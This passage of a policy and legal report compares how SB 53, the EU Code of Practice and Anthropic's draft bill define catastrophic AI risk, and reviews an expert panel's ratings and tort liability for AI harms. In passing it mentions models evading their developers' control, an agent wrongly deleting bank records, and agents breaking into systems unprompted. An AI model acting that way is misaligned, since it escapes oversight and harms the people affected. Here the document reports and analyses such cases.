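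Binding duties on developers to evaluate their models are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, and only the EU imposed such a duty.

### Deaths and dollars in American law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and its central term is "catastrophic risk". Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that found no direct counterpart to this term in EU law.

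Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could foreseeably and materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
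- evading the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude many kinds of harm. Suppose the deletion flaw strikes 3,000 companies, and each company's customers lose a total of $10 million. The losses add up to $30 billion, but a court might well treat them as 3,000 separate incidents, each far below the threshold. Schwab and colleagues report that SB 53 has no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are individually too small. It is also doubtful that the customers' losses count as property damage. And an agent that deletes records it has permission to delete has not committed theft or escaped anyone's control.

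The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026, may rely on a similar term. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their procedures for assessing catastrophic risk. Licensed private auditors would then judge whether those procedures reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists catastrophic risk as a defined term but gives no threshold in deaths or dollars. The definition would also set the scope of the audits.

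The AI developer Anthropic has also drafted a bill, a confidential text that Politico obtained and reported on in October 2026. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it might cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. An independent evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge to stop the release.

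The figures in Anthropic's draft are close to those in California's SB 53, but they determine when the government may keep a product off the market, while SB 53's determine which risks a developer must plan for and disclose. A high threshold is easier to defend for a ban than for a duty to study a risk.

Nobody can precisely forecast the damage and deaths from a disaster before a model's release. This weakens the main argument for numerical thresholds, which is that everyone knows where they stand. In practice, a judge would have to ask whether a disaster of roughly the threshold size was plausible, so TechSpot's joke that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths would apparently be no problem is a little unfair.

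The EU's Code uses much lower thresholds for reporting harm that has already happened. Under the European Commission's text, a signatory must report even a single death within ten days of learning that its model was involved. It has fifteen days to report serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment.

### The official lists and the thirteen categories

The table compares these texts with the categories Uuk and colleagues found. "Compulsory" means every signatory of the Code must assess the risk, and "example" means the Code only suggests it. The American column covers SB 53 and Anthropic's draft, and a "yes" there applies only to incidents above the threshold.

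| Category | Recital 110 | Code of Practice | SB 53 and Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes | Compulsory | Yes |
| Democracy | Yes | Compulsory for manipulation, otherwise an example | No |
| Discrimination | Yes | Example | No |
| Economy | Only "economic security" | Only "economic security", as an example | No |
| Environment | No | Example | No |
| Fundamental rights | Yes | Compulsory for manipulation, otherwise one of the five types | No |
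| Governance | No | No | No |
| Harms to non-humans | No | Example | No |
| Information | Yes | Compulsory for manipulation, otherwise an example | No |
| Irreversible change | No | Only as a contributing characteristic | No |
| Power | No | Example | No |
| Security | Yes | Compulsory for cyberattacks | Yes, for cyberattacks |
| Warfare | Yes | Compulsory | Yes, but only biological weapons in Anthropic's draft |

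The Code mentions almost every kind of risk but requires signatories to act on few of them. A signatory can consider inequality or the concentration of power, conclude that neither is a systemic risk of its model, and take no further action on them. California does not require developers to consider them at all. Every list includes weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which typically cause harm through an event with a date and identifiable victims. The gradual harms that Uuk and colleagues thought typical of systemic risk are mostly optional or missing.

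### Critics of the definitions

Philipp Hacker, Lilian Edwards and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the AI Act looks for systemic risk in the wrong place. They would judge a risk by its scale, by whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual harms, by whether it may be irreversible, and by how unpredictably it can spread through connected systems. They then distinguish four levels at which such a risk can arise:

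- **Single model:** a popular model has a bias or fault, which spreads to hiring, lending and every other use of it.
- **Several models:** different companies' models share similar data or designs and fail together.
- **Model and platform:** a platform spreads what a model produces, as when the chatbot Grok generated sexual images of people without their consent at scale on X.
- **Model and institution:** a public body or bank makes a model part of its decisions, as when predictive policing software turns old biases into new patrol patterns.

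The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so its definition suits a fault in a single model but poorly fits failures that come from interaction between models. A developer could test its own model thoroughly without learning whether a competitor's model would make the same mistake on the same day, which the evidence on shared errors suggests is likely. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh also see no reason why large-scale discrimination or false output should count as systemic only when it comes from a frontier model.

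Some consider the EU's Digital Services Act a better approach to systemic risk. It imposes systemic-risk duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whatever technology they use. The number of users is a good guide to how many people a fault will affect, but a threshold based on it would miss a model with few users, even if one of them was using it to design a pathogen. Critics of the Act also complain that it never defines systemic risk, which leaves the meaning open to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms.

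Carey argues that "systemic risk" in the AI Act is a stand-in for uncertainty. Lawmakers added the term late, after the release of ChatGPT, when they feared that general-purpose models could do great damage but did not know what kind. In finance, the term refers to failures that people have observed and studied. Carey thinks its use in the AI Act postpones the question of what the danger is, and that companies end up answering it.

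Signatories to the Code cannot decide that weapons or cyberattacks are outside their concern, so this objection applies only to other risks. For those, the developer compiles the list and applies the tests, and it has a commercial reason to find few systemic risks. It must report its reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, so the decision can at least be challenged.

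Carey also identifies a gap between models and systems. The systemic-risk duties concern models, but harm usually comes from the systems businesses build with them, and the Act regulates a system strictly only if it falls into a predefined high-risk class. Software that decides who gets a loan is in such a class, but the bank's agent, which merges duplicate accounts, probably isn't. The Code narrows this gap by having developers consider the systems in which they can reasonably expect their models to operate, but a developer can't foresee every permission a customer will grant.

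The Swedish trade board's report concerns harms that the Code's fourth specified risk, manipulation, appears to cover but mostly doesn't. Lund divides them into informational risks to the supply of reliable knowledge, cognitive risks to how people interpret what they read, and behavioural risks to the choices they make. These harms come from systems that companies have optimised to hold attention or sell things. They can occur without anyone trying to distort people's beliefs, so the term "strategic distortion" fits them awkwardly. Lund compares these systems to medicines and food additives, whose makers must assess the effects on the population before selling them.

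That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a drug company can run a trial in which some patients don't take the drug, but it is hard to find a population that recommendation systems have not already reached. Lund acknowledges that there is little systematic evidence of the effects on trade, the board's own subject. Lund does not propose new legislation, and the report recommends applying existing laws more clearly, improving access to data and increasing the capacity to enforce the rules.

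### The case for a short list

A practical reply to these critics is that developers can test for a short list of risks and a regulator can check the results. A laboratory can test whether a model helps a novice plan the production of a pathogen, but no test before release can show how the model will affect trust in elections over ten years. The Code reflects this reasoning. For each of the four specified risks, a signatory must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if measurable levels are unsuitable.

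Testing also takes time and people. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks, and it generally requires outside evaluators as well as the developer's own. In the statement published with the Future of Life Institute's edition, the drafters recommend a staff of 100 for the Commission's AI safety unit and a total of 200 to implement the Act. If the Code made all thirteen categories compulsory, officials might receive long reports on each that they had no way to verify.

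This is a good reason to keep the compulsory tests few, at least until researchers can measure more of the gradual harms. It matters much less for deciding who should pay, because courts and compensation funds usually act after harm has occurred, when there may be evidence that no test could have provided. For example, discrimination is on the Code's optional list, but rejected applicants can already sue over it.

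### Why a duty to assess gives victims no damages

If the bank's model developer ignored Article 55 of the AI Act and never looked for systemic risks, the Commission could fine it, but the customers would get none of the money. Some other EU digital laws include a right to compensation. Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives one to people harmed by unlawful use of their data, and Article 54 of the Digital Services Act gives one to users harmed by a platform's breach of its duties. The AI Act has no equivalent, though it lets people complain to a regulator.

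The Digital Omnibus left this arrangement in place. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Even for these, the European Union left victims' remedies to national law.

A breach of the Act might still help a claimant in a national court. German law, for instance, lets people sue over the breach of a statute meant to protect them. The customers would have to persuade the court that Article 55 protects individuals like them and not only the general public, which is far from certain.

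The Code also requires signatories to allocate responsibility for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that this means assigning roles inside the company: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is sound. A manager who "owns" the risk of cyberattacks has to manage it, but that does not by itself make the company owe anything to a hospital that suffers one.

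Incident reports may be more useful to victims. A signatory must record who was harmed, the chain of events and the root cause, which is much of what a claimant has to prove. But the reports go to the AI Office under confidentiality rules, and the Code does not treat reporting an incident as an admission of wrongdoing. The bank's customers would still need a court to order the developer to hand over its records.

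## What an expert panel said about severity and responsibility

The thirteen categories and the legal lists don't rank risks by severity, and most of the risks are too new to rank by past losses. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each of 24 risks could do by 2030, who would suffer from it, and who was responsible for addressing it.

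### How the panel worked

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers in between, so they can learn from each other's reasons without deferring to whoever is most famous. The first round was in September 2025. In October and November, the researchers showed participants the panel's ratings and comments and let them revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

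The 24 risks were the subdomains of MIT's AI Risk Repository. Apart from one question about their top concerns, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. As a result, some risks had far more raters than others. For example, 163 experts said they knew about opaque models, but only 34 said they knew about environmental harm.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm. Giving 15 points to the top level meant a 15% chance of a catastrophe. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here:

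| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
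| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global collapse of democracy |

The severity scale has no level for a loss of $50 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion because some current annual losses were already estimated to be above that figure, and the change left a gap in the scale. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, told experts to rate a risk by its most severe kind of harm, so a risk could be rated catastrophic without killing anyone.

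These thresholds are far higher than those in California's SB 53, but SB 53 requires the damage to come from a single incident and the panel's scale does not. The panel's "catastrophic" level therefore includes both a pandemic and five years of fraud. One expert wrote that AI scams already exceeded a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently dividing $100 billion by the five years of the forecast. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each spent a year out of work, the loss would count as a catastrophe even if society as a whole were flourishing.

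### Eighteen risks above 10%

Experts first assumed "business as usual", in which companies and governments carry on as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. Under this assumption, the average estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. They then assumed "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

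| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe under business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, or races to release AI | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
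| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

The order of these five is not very meaningful because their average severity differs by only 0.05 points and the intervals overlap. The intervals show roughly how much the averages might change with a different group of similar experts, but not how wrong such experts might be as a group.

The panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic mitigations, and five stayed above 10%. Three of those five are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The environmental figure is the least reliable because few experts rated that risk.

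Neither the Code of Practice's compulsory list nor SB 53 covers environmental harm, inequality or concentrated power, so the panel's ratings support the complaint that those lists are too short. The lists can still be defended on the grounds that such effects are hard to test for. Experts said these risks persist largely because of economic structure. One called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it.

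The 18 risks are not independent, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against adding up their figures. For example, a pathogen designed with AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%.

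Some of the 24 risks cause others, and the thirteen categories have the same problem. Experts handled this inconsistently. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms, such as unsafe releases. Another gave opacity a low rating because its consequences already appeared under other headings.

### How far to trust the probabilities

These probabilities measure the experts' beliefs, and for most of the risks there is no record of past catastrophes to check them against. The experts also disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, which an average can hide. If eight experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and two put it at 90%, the average is about 20%, even though none of them gave an estimate close to that.

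The panel may also have been unusually worried. It consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and each rated the risks closest to their own work. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey. About 4% of those who named an employer type worked at a frontier AI company. Others may have stood to gain from greater concern about AI. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* quotes one participant who co-founded a business that sells an AI governance platform. The experts could still be right, and worry about AI extends well beyond risk specialists. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, although this doesn't confirm any particular probability.

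Forecasting tournaments, in which participants estimate the chances of future events, have produced much lower figures than the panel's. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. These estimates don't necessarily conflict with the panel's, because one of the tournaments required 800 million deaths, while the panel's scale required 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or something comparable. The figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the definitions and how much from who made the estimates. Who made them may explain part of it, because earlier research found that subject experts often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do.

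Saeri and colleagues add that their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms. That is a generous standard, since estimates of 2% and 20% would meet it. The difference may not matter much for prevention, because few people would board an aircraft with even a 2% chance of crashing, but it would matter to an insurer, whose premium could be ten times too high or too low.

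The comparison between the two scenarios is less informative than it looks. The researchers described each scenario in one sentence because they feared that more detail would anchor the answers. One expert might have imagined voluntary safety tests and another an international treaty. The researchers also didn't ask which measures would work. A panellist noticed that the estimates tended to fall by round numbers such as 5 or 10 points, and wondered how much of that was cognitive bias.

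An earlier survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), asked 76 experts whether 27 measures by developers would reduce four systemic risks. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would help, and 62% to 87% said the same of independent audits before release. These results are compatible with the Delphi panel's more pessimistic figures, because a measure can reduce a risk and still leave most of it. Respondents also had to assume that the law required each measure, developers carried it out well and competent regulators supervised them. None of the eight measures the survey recommended as priorities would compensate anyone.

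It is also unclear how much of the estimated harm AI would add. Under Slattery's forum post *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), the commenter Vasco Grilo asked whether the probabilities would be much different if they covered every source of harm. If not, he suggested, AI may simply have become associated with risks that already existed. One panellist raised a similar problem about a medical formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so that they miss out on transplants. The harm could include every resulting death, or only the deaths that another available test would have prevented. A court deciding causation would normally ask which deaths the other test would have prevented. The survey didn't specify which deaths to count, so even accurate estimates of total harm wouldn't show how much a defendant should pay.

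### Who is exposed and who is responsible

The panel also rated seven groups from 1 to 5 on their vulnerability to each risk and their responsibility for addressing it. In the example of the deleted bank records, the customers and the unpaid landlord are "affected stakeholders", the study's term for people AI affects even if they don't use it.

The panel rated users and affected stakeholders as the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Affected stakeholders scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility on most of them. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly all the risks, and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) scored the same on most.

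Infrastructure providers, which supply computing power or data, had a vulnerability rating of 2 for most risks. Their responsibility is less clear, because Saeri and colleagues call it "comparatively low" in one passage and include it among "moderate to high" ratings in another. It is also harder to judge because the group combines two kinds of supplier. A cloud company can cut off a dangerous customer's access, which the seller of a dataset cannot do.

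The experts also assigned deployers moderate to high responsibility for many risks. They agreed most strongly on who was most vulnerable or most responsible, and much less on those in the middle. This weaker agreement is unfortunate for liability questions, because the difficult cases often concern how to divide a loss between a developer and a deployer.

Some panellists thought the deployer should be primarily responsible. One argued that a deployer has the most control over privacy because it decides what data to collect, how long to keep it and which suppliers to use. Another thought it wrong to hold model developers primarily responsible for security, because the weaknesses lie in the whole system and no system can be expected to secure itself. Both arguments apply to the bank, which connected the agent to live records and gave it permission to delete them.

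The argument for holding developers responsible is that they are well placed to prevent harm. One expert said that developers choose the design and the default settings, so they affect everything that others build. A single improvement to a model can protect thousands of banks, while each bank can protect only its own customers.

### Responsibility for a risk and liability for a loss

The study's definition of responsibility has three parts:

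- **Obligation:** how far the group should lead efforts to address the risk.
- **Capability:** how far it has the skills and resources to do so.
- **Causal influence:** how far it causes or contributes to the resulting harm.

Experts gave one rating for all three together. A 5 for developers might mean that they cause most of the harm, or only that nobody else understands the models well enough to fix them.

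Liability, unlike the panel's responsibility ratings, depends on whether a legal rule requires a particular party to pay for a particular loss. Suppose the model developer had warned the bank to require human approval for every deletion, and the bank had switched that safeguard off. The developer might still be the company most able to make such agents safer, and so deserve a 5 on the panel's scale, but a court could make the bank pay for the entire loss.

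The ratings also are not shares of a loss, because developers and governments can both be "primarily responsible" for the same risk, whereas a court that divides damages must make the shares add up to 100%. Governments seldom pay damages for failing to regulate, even though the panel rated them among the most responsible. One panellist thought this high rating was a mistake and compared it to blaming judges for crimes, arguing that a regulator's job is to make others address the risk.

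It can also make sense for a party to pay for harm it isn't responsible for. An insurer compensates a policyholder because it has agreed to, and a public fund may pay victims because nobody else can. Insurers don't appear as a separate group in the study.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values. More data would not settle where liability should fall in a supply chain. The panel's expertise in AI gives some weight to its views on prevention but less to its views on what is fair, and jurors may see the matter differently.

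### Whether the result fits product liability

Saeri and colleagues describe the high rating for developers as "consistent with product-liability frameworks", which they say hold those closest to the design choices accountable. Product liability does focus on the maker, and several panellists gave the maker's control over design as their reason. But the rating gives no particular reason to choose product liability, since it is equally consistent with negligence, strict liability, a tax on developers or stricter regulation, all of which can put pressure on the company that makes the model.

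Product liability also requires a defect, and many of the panel's risks don't depend on one. An AI system that does accountants' work cheaply and well may add to unemployment, but it is not defective. One expert compared its maker to a solar-cell manufacturer, who should not have to answer for lost coal-mining jobs. The expert thought the employers who adopt the technology should take responsibility for the workers they displace.

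Misuse raises a similar difficulty. Another panellist argued that knife makers would end up making only blunt knives if they were more responsible for stabbings than the attackers. Product liability law is mostly consistent with this view, because a knife is not defective for being sharp. The analogy is weaker for a model that gives expert help to a novice making a biological weapon, since the developer may be able to block that help while leaving the model useful for nearly everything else. A claimant could argue that such a block is a reasonable alternative design, but would have to show that it works.

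The doctrine has no role for governments, which the panel rated as highly as developers for responsibility, and little role for a deployer that builds an agent for its own use. It fits the panel's result best where the model itself malfunctions and causes a kind of injury the law already recognises.

### The gap between exposure and responsibility

The people most exposed to the risks are not the ones best able to reduce them. The same is true of aviation, where passengers die in crashes that engineers and regulators are best able to prevent. Saeri and colleagues argue that standards, enforcement and liability correct this mismatch in such industries, and that comparable mechanisms for AI are new or missing. The panel's ratings give some support to the externality argument, because they show that many specialists see the same mismatch.

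However, the panel also considered developers vulnerable, rating them 3 or 4 for most risks. Saeri and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to lawsuits, reputational damage and action by regulators. If the experts are right, developers already face some pressure, but the ratings don't show whether it is strong enough, because a 4 might represent a manageable fine or the collapse of the company.

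MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists regulation, liability, mandatory insurance and transparency requirements as ways to change developers' incentives. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts to compare them. One panellist suggested that developers could jointly own an insurance company and use it to police one another's safety. Each would have a financial reason to object to a competitor's reckless release, but this would work only if the most reckless developers joined.

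Changing developers' incentives would probably do less to reduce inequality and concentrated power. Saeri and colleagues attribute these risks to the structure of markets and call for competition policy and labour protections, which a developer's safety team cannot provide. A developer that paid for every malfunction of its models could still gain enormous power, perhaps because its models were so reliable.

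## Which categories of harm a lawsuit can reach

An expert can hold developers responsible for a risk without naming anyone they have wronged, but a lawsuit needs a claimant. The table sorts Uuk and colleagues' thirteen risk categories by how easily a claimant could prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The sorting is this report's own, and a lawyer could reasonably move some categories to another row.

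| Group | Categories | Who could sue | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Event harm:** large harm from an identifiable event with identifiable victims | Control, security, warfare | Injured people and owners of damaged property | A criminal or a foreign state often comes between the developer and the harm, and much of the loss is purely economic |
| **Mass individual harm:** many separate injuries that the law already recognises | Discrimination, fundamental rights | Each affected person, usually as part of a group | Victims may not know about the harm, and its cause lies inside an opaque model |
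| **Diffuse harm:** a loss spread across society in which no one person has a claim | Democracy, information, economy, power, irreversible change, most of environment | Usually nobody, except sometimes a public official | No personal injury, and too many causes |
| **No ordinary claim** | Governance, harms to non-humans | Nobody | No separate loss, or victims that can't sue |

The rows describe typical cases. People who live beside a gas turbine that powers a data centre can sue over its fumes, so environmental harm is mostly, not entirely, diffuse. Harm to democracy is also diffuse, but a candidate may have her own claim over a faked video.

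### Whether a chatbot is a product

Victims of event harm or mass individual harm could sue under product liability law if courts treated AI models as products. The best-known American ruling came in the Florida case *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after allegedly becoming obsessed with a chatbot, and she sued its maker for defective design. The company argued that software can't be a product because it isn't a tangible good. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

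The company also argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech. The judge found that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Futurism. But *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) quotes a more cautious line from the same ruling, that she was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage", so the defence could return later in such a case. She also kept Google as a defendant because it had allegedly supplied the underlying technology while knowing the risks. This matters for systemic risk because the developer is often one step removed from the product that does the damage.

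Hilbert sees American courts converging on the view that AI companies are legally responsible for what their systems do. He relies on four cases, but in three of them, including Garcia's, the court only allowed a claim to continue. The fourth, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, concerns social media. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features that harmed young users. The judge had ruled that Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect a company's own design choices. The verdict shows that a jury will make a technology company pay for a harmful design, but a finding of negligence doesn't require the design to be a product.

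The next test is under way in the San Francisco Superior Court, where *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought a group of lawsuits against OpenAI before one court in February. There are twelve, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), and the families were still pursuing them at the start of December. In a separate suit over a suicide, Google argues that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). If courts accept that argument, claimants will have to blame the developer's design choices, such as leaving out a safeguard, rather than a particular answer.

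These lawsuits concern suicide and delusion, which fit none of the thirteen categories well. They are still the best guide to how courts would treat larger harms, because the same doctrines apply.

### An attack on a hospital network

Suppose a criminal gang uses a general-purpose model to find a weakness in a hospital chain's software and write ransomware that locks its computers. The example is realistic, since Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that attackers use AI in real operations. The hospitals are offline for nine days. A patient dies because her ambulance has to drive past the nearest emergency room. The hospitals spend $20 million on repairs and lose $60 million in income, and an independent laboratory that analyses their blood samples loses $2 million.

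Nobody can find the gang. The patient's family therefore sues the hospitals, for weak security, and the developer of the model.

The developer will first argue that it owed the patient nothing because she never used its model. American courts are reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime, and they haven't yet settled when an AI developer should be. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son, is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his delusions about her (Fortune, 2025). A federal judge let a related suit proceed in April 2026, but the ruling decided only whether the federal court should wait for the state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has filed a motion, which a court may reject,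 arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Some claimants try to get around the problem with a narrower duty. Edelson's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint by a law firm that represents people suing technology companies, accuses OpenAI of negligent entrustment. The standard example is lending a car to someone you know is drunk. This theory would help the patient's family if the developer had already flagged the gang's account for suspicious requests and left it open, but not if the gang looked like any other customer or had downloaded the model.

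If the court finds a duty, the developer will argue that the gang's crime was a superseding cause, meaning that it broke the chain of causation. The argument fails if the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. *Operational Agency* (2026) takes this principle from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. For example, a hotel that never repairs its locks can't escape liability because a burglar chose to break in. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would allow the defence only when the criminal used sophisticated means to get past the model's safeguards. Otherwise, a developer could build weak safeguards and then blame whoever defeated them.

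This makes foreseeability the centre of the case. The family could quote the industry's leaders, as four advocacy groups did in a November 2026 lawsuit against five AI companies. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. But a prediction of general disaster is weak evidence that a ransomware attack on a hospital was foreseeable. A test report showing the model breaking into similar networks would be much better evidence. *Acting with AI* argues that foreseeing harm in general may establish a duty but can't show how to divide fault among several parties.

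The family must then prove that more care would have prevented the attack. The developer will say that the gang could have used a competitor's model or done the work by hand. If the family argues that better training would have made the model refuse, it must show how a different training choice would have changed the behaviour of a system with billions of parameters. Hilbert thinks the problem is access to evidence more than legal principle, and would make the company prove it took care once a foreseeable kind of harm has occurred. Some statutes and bills ease the burden of proof in a similar way.

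Even if the family wins, the other losses may go uncompensated. Every court recognises the patient's death as an injury. The hospitals' lost income, and probably most of their repair bill, is purely economic loss, and the developer usually owes strangers no duty to avoid causing it. The laboratory's claim is even weaker. In this example, the developer could owe a few million dollars for the death and nothing for the remaining $82 million.

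The family may not collect its whole award either. Suppose the jury assigns 70% of the fault to the gang, 20% to the hospitals and 10% to the developer. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so in a state that lets juries assign fault to an absent criminal, the family receives 30% of its damages. Joint and several liability would let it collect the full amount from either the hospitals or the developer. The rule for dividing damages may therefore matter more to victims of misuse than the choice between negligence and strict liability.

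If the hospitals are in Poland and the developer is in California, the family also has to choose a court. A Polish court would usually apply the law of the place where the damage occurred. But it might lack power over the company, and an American court would have to agree to enforce its judgment. Suing in California avoids both problems, though the developer could still ask the court to send the case abroad. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) describes a father in Lebanon who has joined the California litigation over his son's death.

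A lawsuit is harder still when a local company builds on a foreign model. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that makes a medical chatbot from a freely available American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients can sue the local firm, but it may have little money, and the American developer's liability is unsettled.

If a model breaks into the hospitals without anyone telling it to, as agents did to other targets in 2026, the claim against the developer is stronger because there is no criminal to break the chain of causation. If a foreign government carries out the attack, it will usually be immune from suit. A large enough disaster would leave the developer unable to pay even if the victims won.

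### Voluntary safety standards and reasonable care

The family also has to show what a careful developer would have done. No statute specifies this in detail, but *Catastrophic Liability* argues that voluntary standards already cover much of it.

The paper's main precedent is a 1932 case about a tugboat that lost its cargo in a storm. A working radio receiver could have picked up a weather warning, but the tug didn't have one. Few tugs did at the time, but the court still found the owner careless because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. From this, the paper argues that a court could use NIST's risk framework as a measure of reasonable practice. It adds that developers have strengthened this argument by publicly committing to such standards.

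The paper then applies the argument to one item in NIST's guidance for generative AI, which recommends that organisations "devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Many developers appeared to have no such plan, so the paper concludes that they may already be breaching a duty and would be liable for any damage that follows.

American courts do admit safety standards as evidence, so the first step is sound. The conclusion goes too far, for several reasons.

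The tugboat case shows that a court may require more precaution than is common practice, but not that any particular document sets the right level. NIST presents the plan as a suggested action and lets organisations use the framework "as best suits their needs", so a developer could argue that it considered the suggestion and chose another safeguard. A radio was also cheap to buy and use, whereas withdrawing a leading model could cost a company a large part of its revenue. A jury might still decide that the cost was worth bearing, but NIST's guidance would be only one piece of evidence.

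The lack of a plan must also have caused the harm. In the hospital case, the family would have to show that a developer with a plan would have activated it and restricted the model before the gang used it. Their argument would be much stronger if the developer's tests had shown the model crossing a danger level that competitors treat as a reason to stop.

The evidence that developers lacked such plans dates from 2024, but Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks make it easier for a claimant to say what a careful developer does and to identify a promise the defendant broke. But they also help defendants. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts that developers will cite compliance with industry standards as proof that they were not reckless. If every developer follows the same weak standard, it could protect all of them.

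A developer's promises might create a duty it would not otherwise have. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for negligent undertaking, under which someone who volunteers to protect others must do so with reasonable care. If courts accept such claims, a company's lawyers may advise it to promise less. By contrast, *Catastrophic Liability* predicts that good documentation will lower a careful company's exposure, but that holds only if the records show good decisions.

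Standards mostly help determine whether a defendant breached its duty. They don't give the laboratory a claim for its lost income, and they can't help anyone who has suffered no personal loss.

### Biased screening by many employers

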